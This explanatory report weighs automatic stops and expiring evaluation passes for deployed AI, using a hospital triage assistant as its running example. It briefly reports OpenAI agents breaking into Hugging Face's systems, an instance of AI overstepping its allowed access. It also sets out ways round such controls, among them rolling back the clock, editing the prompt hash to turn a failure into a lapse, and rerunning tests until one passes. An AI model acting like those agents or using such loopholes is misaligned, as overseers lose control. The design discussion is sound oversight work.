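# Automatic stops and enforced evaluation schedules for AI systems: should deployment depend on passing tests?

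## What it means to tie deployment to passing tests

An automatic stop tied to an evaluation schedule controls an AI system that is already in use. The people responsible for the system evaluate it at regular intervals, using planned tests with criteria set in advance. Each pass is valid for a limited time. If the system fails a test or its last pass expires, software restricts it or switches it off without anyone having to decide at that moment. The dispute is over how much should depend on these evaluations.

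Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to sort patients' messages by urgency, so that a nurse sees a message about chest pain before a request for a repeat prescription. Every 7 days the hospital runs an evaluation of ten safety checks, and the assistant must pass all ten to pass the evaluation. A pass is valid for 14 days. The assistant passed on day 0, nobody has completed an evaluation since, and it is now day 15. As far as anyone can tell, the assistant works as well as it did yesterday, and messages keep coming in. Should the assistant keep sorting them?

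The 14 days are the validity period, the time for which the hospital may rely on a passing result before it expires. The planned interval between tests is shorter, and the difference is the slack:

slack = validity period − planned interval = 14 − 7 = 7 days

If the run due on day 7 slips to day 10, nothing happens, because the pass from day 0 still counts. The hospital can even skip the day 7 run, but the assistant must then pass the day 14 run on time. Otherwise, from day 15 the assistant is in a state of lapse, meaning that its last passing evaluation is older than the rules allow. With a validity period of 7 days, one late run would cause a lapse. With 60 days, lapses would be rare, but the hospital might be relying on a result from two months ago. The length of the period therefore needs a justification. In a related setting, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability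 Safety Case* (2026) recommends that anyone who reviews a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) should find out how long it stays valid and what justifies that length.

### Gate, failure, lapse and kill switch

People often run four different things together when they talk about stopping an AI system.

A deployment gate is a check that a system must pass before anyone releases or updates it. The hospital's gate came before its IT staff first connected the assistant to the message queue. Most large AI developers have published rules of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and lists nine with conditions for halting a deployment. Under xAI's policy, a model is fit for deployment only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about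 biology and chemistry. A gate does not protect against faults that first appear after release, such as in the sixth week of use.

An automatic stop restricts or switches off a running system when a condition that people set in advance is met, without requiring a new human decision. To work, it needs an enforcement point, a component that can refuse a request or an action once permission has lapsed. In the hospital, this could be the software that passes each message to the assistant.

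Either a failed test or a lapsed one, meaning a test that wasn't run on time, can trigger the stop. If the assistant fails by ranking some of the chest-pain messages as routine, the hospital has those messages as evidence of a fault. If a test lapses, the hospital only lacks recent evidence, perhaps because the test server was down or the one person who knows how to run the checks was on leave.

A failed run can be much stronger evidence of a fault than a missed one, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assistant has developed a serious fault, and that the ten checks catch such a fault 90% of the time and wrongly fail a sound assistant 5% of the time. After a failed run, the chance of a fault is about 27%. After a run missed because the server was down, it is still 2%. But people may put off tests they expect to go badly. If a missed run is three times as likely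 with a faulty assistant as with a sound one, the chance of a fault after a missed run rises to about 6%. In all these cases the assistant is more likely to be sound than faulty. If the hospital switches off an assistant that turns out to have had no fault warranting it, that is a false stop.

The two conditions also differ in timing. If the assistant fails on day 7, its pass from day 0 is still valid for another week, so the rules have to state that a new failure overrides an old pass. A stop on failure would then come on day 7, while a stop on lapse comes on day 15.

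A test schedule becomes an automatic stop only if something happens to the running system when a test date passes without a result. Some of the policies that METR compared set testing intervals, which don't by themselves stop a system. The policy from Naver, a South Korean internet company, sets a goal of quarterly evaluations for the risk of losing control of a system, and Microsoft's requires a first-stage assessment of the models it covers at least every six months.

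A person uses an emergency kill switch, or a government orders its use, because something has gone wrong or seems about to, so the switch doesn't depend on a test or a schedule. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) or a whole company account. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains a bill from two members of the US House of Representatives that would give federal officials a similar power, allowing them to order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. On day 15 the hospital has had no incident, so nobody has a reason to use a kill switch. A lapse therefore needs its own rule, or the assistant will keep running.

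### Why a pass grows old

The case for giving a test pass an expiry date is that much can change after the test, and much of that change happens outside the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions. It treats the thing being tested as a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and the setting in which it runs. The evidence then applies to that configuration at the time of the test.

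The hospital's assistant could come to differ from the configuration that was tested. For example, its underlying model may change because vendors retire old versions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use, cites OpenAI's practice of giving customers advance notice and a transition window before it retires a model.

 

With the kind of notice *Beyond Training* describes, the hospital at least knows the date of a change. Other changes come from within the hospital. A nurse manager adds a line to the prompt for the flu season. Someone connects the assistant to the appointment book, so a ranking error that used to cause a delay can now make a patient lose an appointment. A new children's clinic opens, and its messages are unlike any in the ten checks.

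Patients change as well. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) says that evidence about AI systems decays partly because people change their behaviour in response to the system they use. Patients might learn, for instance, that the words "chest pain" get a reply within the hour. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the ways a deployed system fails also change, and names medical systems among the fields where this matters. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking a system at Anthropic and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. Earlier tests could not have deliberately targeted them. A pass can therefore lose value even if the assistant hasn't changed since day 0, because people have learned new ways to fool it.

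Some of these changes are events that the hospital can see, so it can repeat the tests when they occur. Others, such as a slow shift in how patients write, have no specific date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of AI governance with aviation certification, therefore asks for approvals to expire both after certain events and after a set time, with a named party who must start the new check. It criticizes AI governance documents for remaining valid by default, whereas under DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, the applicant has to show that an approval still holds. This slightly overstates the problem, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the clauses that METR quotes, requires developers to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if its reasoning is no longer valid. However,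 this requirement is weaker than making permission to deploy expire.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) comes closer, treating permission to deploy as a continuing state that a regulator can suspend or revoke. The grounds it lists are incidents, faulty evidence, changes beyond the approved scope and new policy thresholds. These are all events, and none would cover the hospital on day 15. Srivastava's specification also accounts for the passage of time, giving each piece of evidence a review date and an expiry date. Each piece also has a list of the components it depends on, so that a change to the prompt cancels only the results that relied on the prompt. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the specification in practice.

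### The train driver's vigilance device

Railways have an older and simpler version of the same arrangement. In case a driver alone in the cab falls ill or asleep, a vigilance device stops the train unless the driver does something at regular intervals, such as pressing a button or moving a control. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) gives the timings for a freight train with a lone driver: a warning light comes on after 40 seconds without input, a warning sounds after 50, and the emergency brake is applied after 60. EU law (EUR-Lex, 2025) allows a limit of between 5 and 60 seconds and also requires a warning first. It treats one unbroken press as inactivity after a minute at most, so a driver can't keep the train running by resting a bag on the pedal.

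The brake comes on after sixty seconds without a sign that the driver is well, even if nobody has found anything wrong. This is a stop on lapse, in which warnings take the place of slack. Niki Mok, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, points out that pressing the button easily becomes routine and that the device detects neither microsleep nor distraction. A driver can therefore keep pressing the button without being alert, just as a hospital assistant could pass its ten checks without being safe.

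If the checking device itself breaks, it cannot give a result either way. To fail closed is to stop in that situation, and to fail open is to keep running. ARTC wants the device to fail closed where possible. It must be working before the train can start, and a fault in its signals while the train is moving should trigger the emergency brake. The US rule for passenger trains, which FindLaw's *Automated monitoring* (2025) reproduces, lets the train fail open under certain conditions. The train may continue if a second qualified person rides in the cab or the driver stays in constant contact with another crew member. The railway must repair the device or stop leading the train with that locomotive at the next terminal or daily inspection, whichever comes first. The hospital has the same problem if the database of test results goes down. The database may well hold a valid pass, but the enforcement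 point cannot check for it.

Even the stricter Australian standard lets staff bypass the brake by isolating a broken device under an authorised procedure, so that the train can proceed. ARTC calls any other way of disabling the device "circumvention". The hospital's equivalent of isolation is a waiver, a recorded permission to keep running without meeting a requirement. For example, the medical director could sign a note on day 15 that lets the assistant run until Monday. It would be circumvention if a technician quietly changed the date of the last pass instead.

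The comparison with trains is weakest on what happens after the stop. A stop puts a system into a safe state, which for a train usually means standing still. The hospital has no such obvious choice. It could go back to an earlier version of the assistant, queue every message for nurses to read in order of arrival, or close the message service and ask patients to telephone. Each option has its own risks and may not be available when the hospital needs it. If the earlier version runs on the same servers as the current one, a single breakdown disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

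### Three positions on day 15

Some people think the assistant should stop automatically when it lacks a current passing test result, because it then has no permission to run. They also think that if someone has to decide to stop it, the rule won't be enforced once stopping is inconvenient.

Others would leave the decision to people who work under change control and audit. Change control means reviewing, approving and recording changes to a system before they take effect. In an audit, someone checks whether people followed the rules, usually afterwards and independently. On day 15, a named person would weigh the missing test against the waiting patients and would have to answer for the choice.

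There is also a case for restricting the assistant in steps. On day 15, it might still be allowed to flag urgent messages but not to mark any as routine. The hospital would switch it off only if the lapse continued or the assistant failed a test.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether tests are a good enough basis for the decision, since ten checks cover only a small part of what the assistant does. The second is whether the stop does more harm than it prevents, counting the patients whose messages wait while the assistant is off. The third is whether organisations follow such rules when the date arrives, and a US federal deadline of April 2026 is relevant to that question.

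## How an automatic stop is built, from test record to shutdown

To make its assistant stop automatically on day 15, the hospital needs a test run, a signed record of the result, a clock, a rule that turns records into permission to run, an enforcement point, a safe state, a way to override the rule, and a log. All of these exist in ordinary software, and the main work is connecting them so that the assistant stops when it should and can restart afterwards.

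### The test run and its record

Suppose the test server crashes after the assistant has passed six of the ten checks. The simplest course is to treat the incomplete run as a missed one and keep counting time from the old pass. The hospital shouldn't record a new pass, because four checks are missing, or a failure, because nobody has seen the assistant get anything wrong. *AI Deployment Authorisation* describes a similar step, in which software checks that all the required evidence is present and unaltered before it calculates any score. If something is missing, the system is either refused authorisation or sent to a human reviewer, depending on the policy.

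After a complete run, the test software writes a record with the date, the result, the expiry date and an exact description of the configuration. The description is the hardest part to get right. The proposals use a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. A name such as "triage assistant, version 3" is not enough, because a nurse manager can add a line to the prompt without changing the name. The hospital can hash its prompt, its settings and its list of connected tools. The enforcement point then compares the recorded hashes with those of the assistant that is running now, and if they differ, the pass does not cover the running configuration. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital has no model file to hash and has to trust the version number that the vendor reports.

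The certificate in *AI Deployment Authorisation* is a fuller record of this kind. It lists the deployment and its permitted uses, the version of the policy that applied, the decision and any conditions, a hash of the evidence, an expiry date, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. To get one, a system must score high enough on each of five dimensions (risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability), so a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on another. The certificate's expiry date could stop the assistant on day 15. However, the proposal is only a specification, and no working system exists. It relies mainly on insurers refusing to cover systems without an active certificate, and an uninsured assistant would still run until someone switched it off.

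Parts of an automatic stop exist in a prototype that Zhao describes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference. The prototype ties each test result to a hash of the component and blocks a release if the results don't satisfy a written policy. One example policy requires a chatbot's search component to score above 0.90 at finding relevant documents and the chatbot to score above 0.95 at resisting attempts to trick it. The test records have no expiry field, so a result stands until a component changes or a newer result contradicts it.

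Zhao's software can also produce a record without running a test. In the paper's case study, 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95% join 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%, and the software gives the combined set a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

That is reasonable for a pile of documents, but it would be a poor way to renew the assistant's pass when the children's clinic opens. The average of its scores on adults' messages and children's messages is weak evidence of whether it ranks an adult's chest pain above a child's mild fever, because neither test put the two in the same queue. The record should therefore show whether anyone ran the test, and only a real run should renew the pass.

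### The clock and the rule

If the enforcement point takes the date from the computer it runs on, anyone who can set that computer's clock back can keep the assistant running indefinitely. The hospital can avoid this by using a time service that the assistant's own team doesn't control. It could also count use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with an allowance that falls by one with each operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar budget, which the chip's operator would have to renew with an outside authority. For the hospital, a pass might last for 14 days or 5,000 messages, whichever ran out first. The pass would then run out sooner in a busy week, when a fault would affect more patients.

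The rule itself is short. This version counts in days:

```
function state(config, today):
    record = latest complete, correctly signed record for config
    waiver = correctly signed, unexpired waiver for config

    if there is no record:               s = LAPSED
    else if record.result is "fail":     s = FAILED
    else if today > record.day + 14:     s = LAPSED
    else if today >= record.day + 10:    s = WARNING
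    else:                                s = VALID

    if s is LAPSED or FAILED, and waiver covers s:
        s = OVERRIDDEN

    return s

VALID        run
WARNING      run, and alert the staff
OVERRIDDEN   run, and show who signed the waiver and when it ends
LAPSED       go to the safe state
FAILED       go to the safe state
```

Only the latest record counts, so a failure on day 7 cancels the pass from day 0. A configuration without a record counts as lapsed, so changing the prompt stops the assistant until someone has tested the new configuration. A hospital that changes its prompt every week may find that too strict, and some proposals would let evidence expire in proportion to the size of the change.

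The enforcement point also has to work when it can't reach the database of test results, so it can keep its own copy of the latest record. Because the record has a signature and an expiry date, the copy is enough to establish that the assistant has a valid pass, and a database outage won't stop the assistant until that pass expires. But an enforcement point relying on its copy might miss a new failure. The test service should therefore send failures to it directly, and the hospital might let it rely on its copy for only a day or two.

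A revocable certificate has the same weakness, because revoking it has no effect until notice arrives, whereas an expiry date takes effect even if no message gets through.

### Seven days of slack and what they cost

The table shows how the rule applies to three versions of the hospital's schedule. In each, the assistant passes on day 0 and the next test run is due on day 7.

| Day | Test service works | Service is down for 5 days from day 7 | Service is down for 9 days from day 7 |
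|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Pass, good until day 21 | No run; valid | No run; valid |
| 10 | Valid | Warning | Warning |
| 12 | Valid | Service returns; pass, good until day 26 | Warning |
| 15 | Valid | Valid | Lapsed; assistant stops |
| 16 | Valid | Valid | Service returns; pass, assistant restarts |

The 5-day outage triggers a few alerts at the hospital, and patients notice nothing. The 9-day outage is longer than the 7 days of slack, so the assistant stops on day 15.

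In the worst case, the slack covers an outage of only seven days, and a hospital that wants to rely on it should plan for that case. If the service breaks down on day 7, just before the run, it has to be back on day 14, and the assistant has to pass that same day. If it breaks down on day 1, it can stay down for 13 days without causing a stop, because no run was due during the first six.

On the normal schedule the warning never appears, because a new pass replaces the old one after 7 days. When it does appear, on day 10, the staff have five days left, including day 10. That is enough if they can usually repair the test service in two or three days. If a repair takes a week, the warning should come on day 8. For the same reason, Petrie proposes that the chip's permission last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or bring new permission by satellite link or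 on a storage device.

Slack has a price. Suppose the assistant develops a fault just after it passes on day 0, and that the ten checks would catch it. On the normal schedule the fault goes undetected for up to 7 days. If the hospital misses the day 7 run, the assistant can keep running with the fault until the end of day 14. At 300 messages a day, that is up to 4,200 messages instead of 2,100. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two runs, the average time before a test can catch it goes from 3.5 days to 7. The worst case follows from the schedule:

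longest time undetected = validity period = planned interval + slack

The hospital can shorten this time by giving up slack or by testing more often. Testing every 2 days with a validity period of 9 days would keep the 7 days of slack and cut the worst case from 14 days to 9, but it would require three and a half times as many test runs. The formula only covers faults that the checks can detect. With any other fault, the assistant could keep renewing its pass.

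### Who signs the record

The signature on a test record is cryptographic. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

The hospital's IT team could sign the test record, since it knows the prompt and can sign within minutes of a run. But it also gets the phone calls when the assistant stops, which gives it a reason to pass a doubtful result. The vendor understands the model better, but it doesn't know the hospital's prompt or patients, and it has a product to sell. An outside tester has less stake in the result, but the assistant may lapse if the tester is short of staff one week, so this arrangement needs more slack in its schedule.

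The hospital could also split the job. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a scheme in which an AI agent may plan whatever it likes but can't carry out certain high-risk actions by itself. It works as follows:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do, and a central hub gives the request a random identifier.
2. The agent collects signed statements from separate services, each of which has its own key and confirms one fact. Every statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
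3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifiers and the expiry times, and makes sure that no statement is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs statements from the test system, the code review system and a security scanner before it can release new software. The rule allows the release if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved it, no review comments are open, and the scanner found no serious vulnerabilities. Because each statement contains the identifier, the agent can't reuse last week's test result for today's release.

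For the hospital, the test server might sign the scores, the IT team might sign the configuration hashes, and a clinician might sign the grading of the chest-pain messages, so that none of them could produce a pass alone.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published proof-of-concept code but no measurements of how it performs in use. He says that collecting several statements for every action is too burdensome for routine, high-volume work. The hospital would be unlikely to do it for 300 messages a day, but it could do it on the few occasions when the assistant is about to cancel an appointment, and rely on the 14-day pass for sorting messages.

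If the clinician grades carelessly, the hospital gets a validly signed record of a wrong result. Signing also creates a risk of accidental shutdown. If the hospital loses the signing key and can't replace it, the assistant will lapse within 14 days even if it passes every test. Petrie's proposal has the same problem on a larger scale, because losing every signing key would permanently disable the chips, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places. A thief with the key could keep any chip running, so he also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together.

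### Where the enforcement point sits

The hospital could put the check in its own application, the program that passes each message to the assistant. The application can distinguish messages from tests and can send messages to the nurses' queue when the assistant stops. But the staff who maintain the application can remove the check, and a clinic with its own connection to the model would bypass it.

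If the check sits in the serving platform, the system that runs the model and answers requests from all the hospital's programs, it covers that clinic too. MuleSoft's kill switch cuts off access from outside the agent's own program by blocking the credentials the agent needs to do its work, according to Axios. In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, the agent never holds those credentials. The platform's disadvantage is that it has little information about the hospital. It can refuse to sort a message, but it can't pass that message to a nurse. The application will receive an error instead, and unless someone has programmed it to handle that error, the message may sit unread. The hospital would therefore still need the fallback in its application.

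A check in the chip is the hardest to bypass but the least selective, because stopping a chip stops every program running on it. If the hospital's vendor serves fifty hospitals from the same machines, one lapsed test would also interrupt the forty-nine assistants that had passed theirs. Petrie mentions licences for particular models as future work. For now, a check in the chip makes more sense when the chip's owner is the person who wants to get around the rule.

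### An operating licence on the chip

The best-known proposal for that problem is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It would give every high-performance AI chip for data centres a security module that could require an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The module would block the chip if the licence lapsed. CNAS had export controls in mind, since a smuggled chip would stop working once nobody renewed its licence. The same mechanism might also stop the chip of an owner who refused a legally required check.

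Petrie's later design shows how such a licence could work inside the chip. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero and generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, and the chip checks the signature and raises its allowance. When the allowance is used up, the chip stops until a new licence arrives. Old licences don't work because the number is different each time. To make tampering harder, Petrie would put thousands of these licence-checking circuits on each chip, each controlling a small but necessary part of its work. He estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of a current AI chip.

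*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that a chip's licence has to expire because the chip's owner can't be relied on to let a stop signal through, and concludes that refusing to renew the licence is the only reliable way to switch the chip off remotely. Of the chip proposals, this one is closest to the hospital's arrangement, because a developer might have to pass an audit to get a licence for a very large training run. A chip without a current licence might still be able to do a basic set of safe tasks.

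No chip with Petrie's design exists. CNAS noted in 2024 that leading chips already had many of the necessary features and that some commercial hardware already used operating licences. But those features usually don't protect against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to add adequate protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls hardware enforcement "largely theoretical". Petrie adds that new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and that replacing the chips already in use takes even longer.

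American legislators have chosen a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips before export. According to *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, it includes a clause to ensure that the required mechanisms don't affect how the chips function. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes wording that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. An earlier version would have had the Commerce Department assess whether chips should also have a kill switch or a way to reduce their performance, according to a critical account in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

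The bill has its own version of a lapse. Under a June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the department could require a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country. The owner would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, and the chip would keep running even after a report. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress still has to pass.

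### The safe state and work in progress

In Zhao's case study, the safe state is the previous version of the chatbot. Software samples the chatbot's live answers and measures the percentage that contain factual errors. It alerts the engineers if the error rate exceeds 3%, and also restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. In the example, the rate rises from 2% to 5%, and the software restores the previous version without anyone deciding to do so.

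The example also shows how an earlier version can be a poor safe state. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had started asking about topics the chatbot's documents didn't cover well, and the previous version would presumably have the same gap or a larger one. The paper illustrates the steps with a single chatbot, which shows that they fit together but not that the rollback would help.

An earlier version, such as last year's assistant, also needs a valid pass, or the rule will stop it too. The hospital would therefore have to run all ten checks on both versions every week. A queue that nurses read in order of arrival needs no pass, but the hospital should know in advance which nurses would read it.

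It also has to decide what happens to messages that the assistant is sorting at midnight on day 14. After a lapse, it can let the assistant finish them, because the lapse is no evidence that the assistant has become worse at sorting. After a failure, the assistant should stop immediately, and the nurses should recheck its earlier work. Suppose it fails on day 7 because it ranks some chest-pain messages as routine. The fault may have begun at any time since it passed on day 0, so the nurses should start with the unopened messages it has marked as routine since then.

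Stopping halfway through an action can do damage. If the assistant is moving an appointment and stops after cancelling the old one but before booking the new one, the patient has no appointment. The enforcement point should check permission before the assistant starts the move, then let it finish or undo what it has done. Petrie's chip can't do this, because it stops whatever it is computing when the allowance reaches zero.

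### Overrides and the log

Like a test record, a waiver can be signed, apply to one configuration and expire on a fixed date. It also names the person responsible and gives the reason. When the medical director's waiver expires on Monday, the assistant stops again unless it has passed a test by then, so nobody has to remember to withdraw the waiver.

A waiver for a failure should be harder to get than a waiver for a lapse, because a failure is evidence of a fault. The hospital might require a second signature or allow no waiver at all. It could also attach conditions, such as having a nurse confirm every message that the assistant marks as routine. *AI Deployment Authorisation* provides for conditional approval, for example with extra logging, a human veto or an earlier reassessment.

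The pseudocode has a loophole. If the assistant fails and someone then adds a space to its prompt, the hash changes and the new configuration has no record. The state changes from failed to lapsed, and the easier waiver becomes available. The hospital can close the loophole by carrying a failure over to every later configuration until someone has dealt with it.

The reasons accepted for an override matter as much as the signatures. OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that when the monitoring system raises an alarm, the staff on duty must now pause the activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. The hospital could likewise limit the reasons for waiving a lapse, accepting "the test server is down, and here is the repair order" but not "we are busy".

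The log holds every test result, change of state, waiver, stop and restart. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so if a technician changes the date of an old pass, the later entries no longer match. Someone who controls the entire log could still rewrite all of it, so the hospital can send the latest hash to an outside party each day, which makes any later rewriting detectable. Salfeld-Nebgen's log also keeps the signed statements behind each decision, so an auditor can apply the same rule to them and check whether it gives the same decision.

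### Letting the assistant back in

After a lapse, the assistant needs only a new pass to return to service. The enforcement point has to let test messages through while it blocks those from patients, so that the assistant can take the test.

Re-admission after a failure is more difficult. The pseudocode would accept the first pass that follows, so the hospital could rerun the test until the assistant passed. With the invented figures from earlier, a faulty assistant passes a run 10% of the time. If the runs are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

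Allowing one repeat is defensible, because in the same example most failures come from sound assistants. But a pass after a failure is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. If the chance of a fault is 2% before testing, a pass on the first attempt lowers it to about 0.2%, while a failure followed by a pass raises it to about 3.7%. A second pass in a row would lower it to about 0.4%, so the hospital could require two passes after a failure, with new test messages each time. If it reused the same messages, a fault that went undetected once would probably go undetected again, and the second pass would add little.

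Repairing a fault creates a new configuration, which needs its own pass. The staff should also expand the ten checks to include the messages that exposed the fault. Since a repair can introduce new faults, the first pass after a failure might last only 3 days instead of 14, with the next run due after 2 days.

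## The case for stopping automatically when tests lapse or fail

A hospital could build everything described so far and still leave a manager to decide, on day 15, whether to switch the assistant off. People who want the shutoff to be automatic have four arguments, which rest on different premises. Some best support stopping after a missed test, others stopping a system that is visibly going wrong.

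### If nobody does anything

Suppose the only person who knows how to run the ten checks leaves in March and nobody takes over. Without an automatic stop, the assistant keeps sorting messages because it passed in March, although nobody decided that it should. At 300 messages a day, it will have sorted about 110,000 since its last test if nobody notices until an audit a year later. With the stop, it can sort at most 4,200, and on day 15 the nurses will ask why their queue is filling up.

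So neglect keeps an untested assistant running if there is no stop, and takes it out of service if there is one. To prefer the stop for this reason, one has to accept that:

- hospitals will sometimes neglect the tests, since no patient is waiting for a test result;
- reminders and alerts don't reliably cure the neglect;
- when nobody knows whether a system is still safe, its operator should have to show that it is, and nobody else should have to show that it isn't.

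The last of these places the burden of proof on the operator. *Affirmative safety* (2024) defends that principle for high-risk AI, proposing that developers should have to give a regulator evidence that their activities keep certain risks below limits the regulator has set. A lack of clear signs of danger would not be enough. The proposal is modelled on nuclear power, where a reactor's design must be shown to keep the likely rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests illustrative limits, such as 1 in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from the developer's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

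The default determines who has the burden of proof on day 15. Say a nurse suspects that the assistant ranks children's messages too low. If it keeps running by default, she has to collect examples and persuade a manager to take it out of service. If it stops by default, the people who want it back have to run ten checks, and they already have the test server and test messages.

They may reply that the assistant worked well yesterday. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on that kind of reasoning. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, he wrote that a danger that hadn't yet caused a catastrophe might still cause one next time, unless engineers completely understood it. But Feynman was writing about parts that had already behaved unexpectedly, so his warning fits a failed test better than a missed one.

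The paper also sets no expiry date for evidence, so it has no rule for day 15. It endorses a principle from NIST, the US standards agency, that development and deployment should cease when a system presents unacceptable risks, but on day 15 nobody has found such a risk. The burden of proof justifies a stop on lapse only if evidence loses its value with age. The paper's proposal also covers only advanced systems that could endanger society as a whole, which a triage assistant could not.

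The stop also doesn't impose a very heavy burden, since passing ten checks is far easier than showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. It ensures that the hospital's evidence is recent, but not that there is enough of it.

### A decision made in advance

Managers may forget the tests, but they may also decide to carry on without them. On day 15, the hospital's managers know that a stop will leave nurses with 300 messages a day to read and bring complaints from patients who wait longer. The benefit is much harder to see, because the assistant is probably sound. A manager who weighs the two will be inclined to let it run, and can reason the same way on day 16.

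The commitment argument is that the hospital should decide months earlier, when nobody is under pressure. It assumes that people judge the trade-off better in advance than on the day, that nobody can dispute whether the condition for stopping has been met, and that nobody can easily change the rule once it becomes a burden.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett made an early version of this argument for the developers of the most capable AI models. They proposed that "whenever, and each time" a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, its developer should pause its training and deployment, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause similar work, so the first developer would fall less far behind by stopping. Work would resume only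 when the model reached a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one it had failed.

They described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in how easily a developer could get out of pausing.

| Version | Who checks that developers pause | How a developer could get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Carry on and put up with the criticism |
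| Contract among developers | The other developers | Pay the penalty in the contract |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Break the agreement and pay damages |
| Law | A regulator | Lobby for weaker rules, or rely on a regulator with little wish to enforce them |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least. They thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, and they wanted a legal requirement eventually. They admitted that no empirical evidence yet supported the benefits they expected. They also cited a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though it is easier to agree with this before a pause is due.

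Under the scheme, only a failed evaluation triggers a pause, so a developer can avoid one by never running the evaluations. Alaga and Schuett expected some developers to do this, and suggested whistleblowing, outside investigators and fines. Under a lapse rule, a missing result would also trigger the pause, so a developer would gain nothing by not testing.

The industry adopted something closest to the voluntary version. Since early 2023, METR had been working on a related idea, under which each company names the capabilities it isn't yet ready to handle and promises to halt further development if it reaches them without the right safeguards. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, says that as many as 20 companies had by then signed a commitment, made at a summit in Seoul, to write such a policy. Painter, METR's policy director, says these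 policies have led companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realised that a shortage of them could one day delay their next model. He helped design the policies, so he is not neutral, but the effect is plausible. A hospital that knows its assistant will stop on day 15 has a reason to train a second person to run the tests, even if the stop never happens.

Painter explains that the early proposals also had an escape clause. A developer could continue if it thought that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that its own inaction would make matters worse, as long as it told the authorities and called for state intervention. The developer would judge whether those conditions held. A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

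People can disagree about whether a rule applies even when the rule hasn't changed. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI's models might have entered a risk category in which the company's own policy called for a temporary pause in their development. In September 2026, three years after *Coordinated pausing*, OpenAI was still calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's chief global affairs officer, made that call and also described a deployment gate OpenAI had set for itself, which required its flagship model, Astra, to undergo an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended before more of the company's staff could use it.

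A missed date leaves less room for this kind of dispute. Deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability takes judgement, but anyone can check whether 14 days have passed. In that respect, the commitment argument supports the hospital's lapse rule better than it supports the policies AI companies have written.

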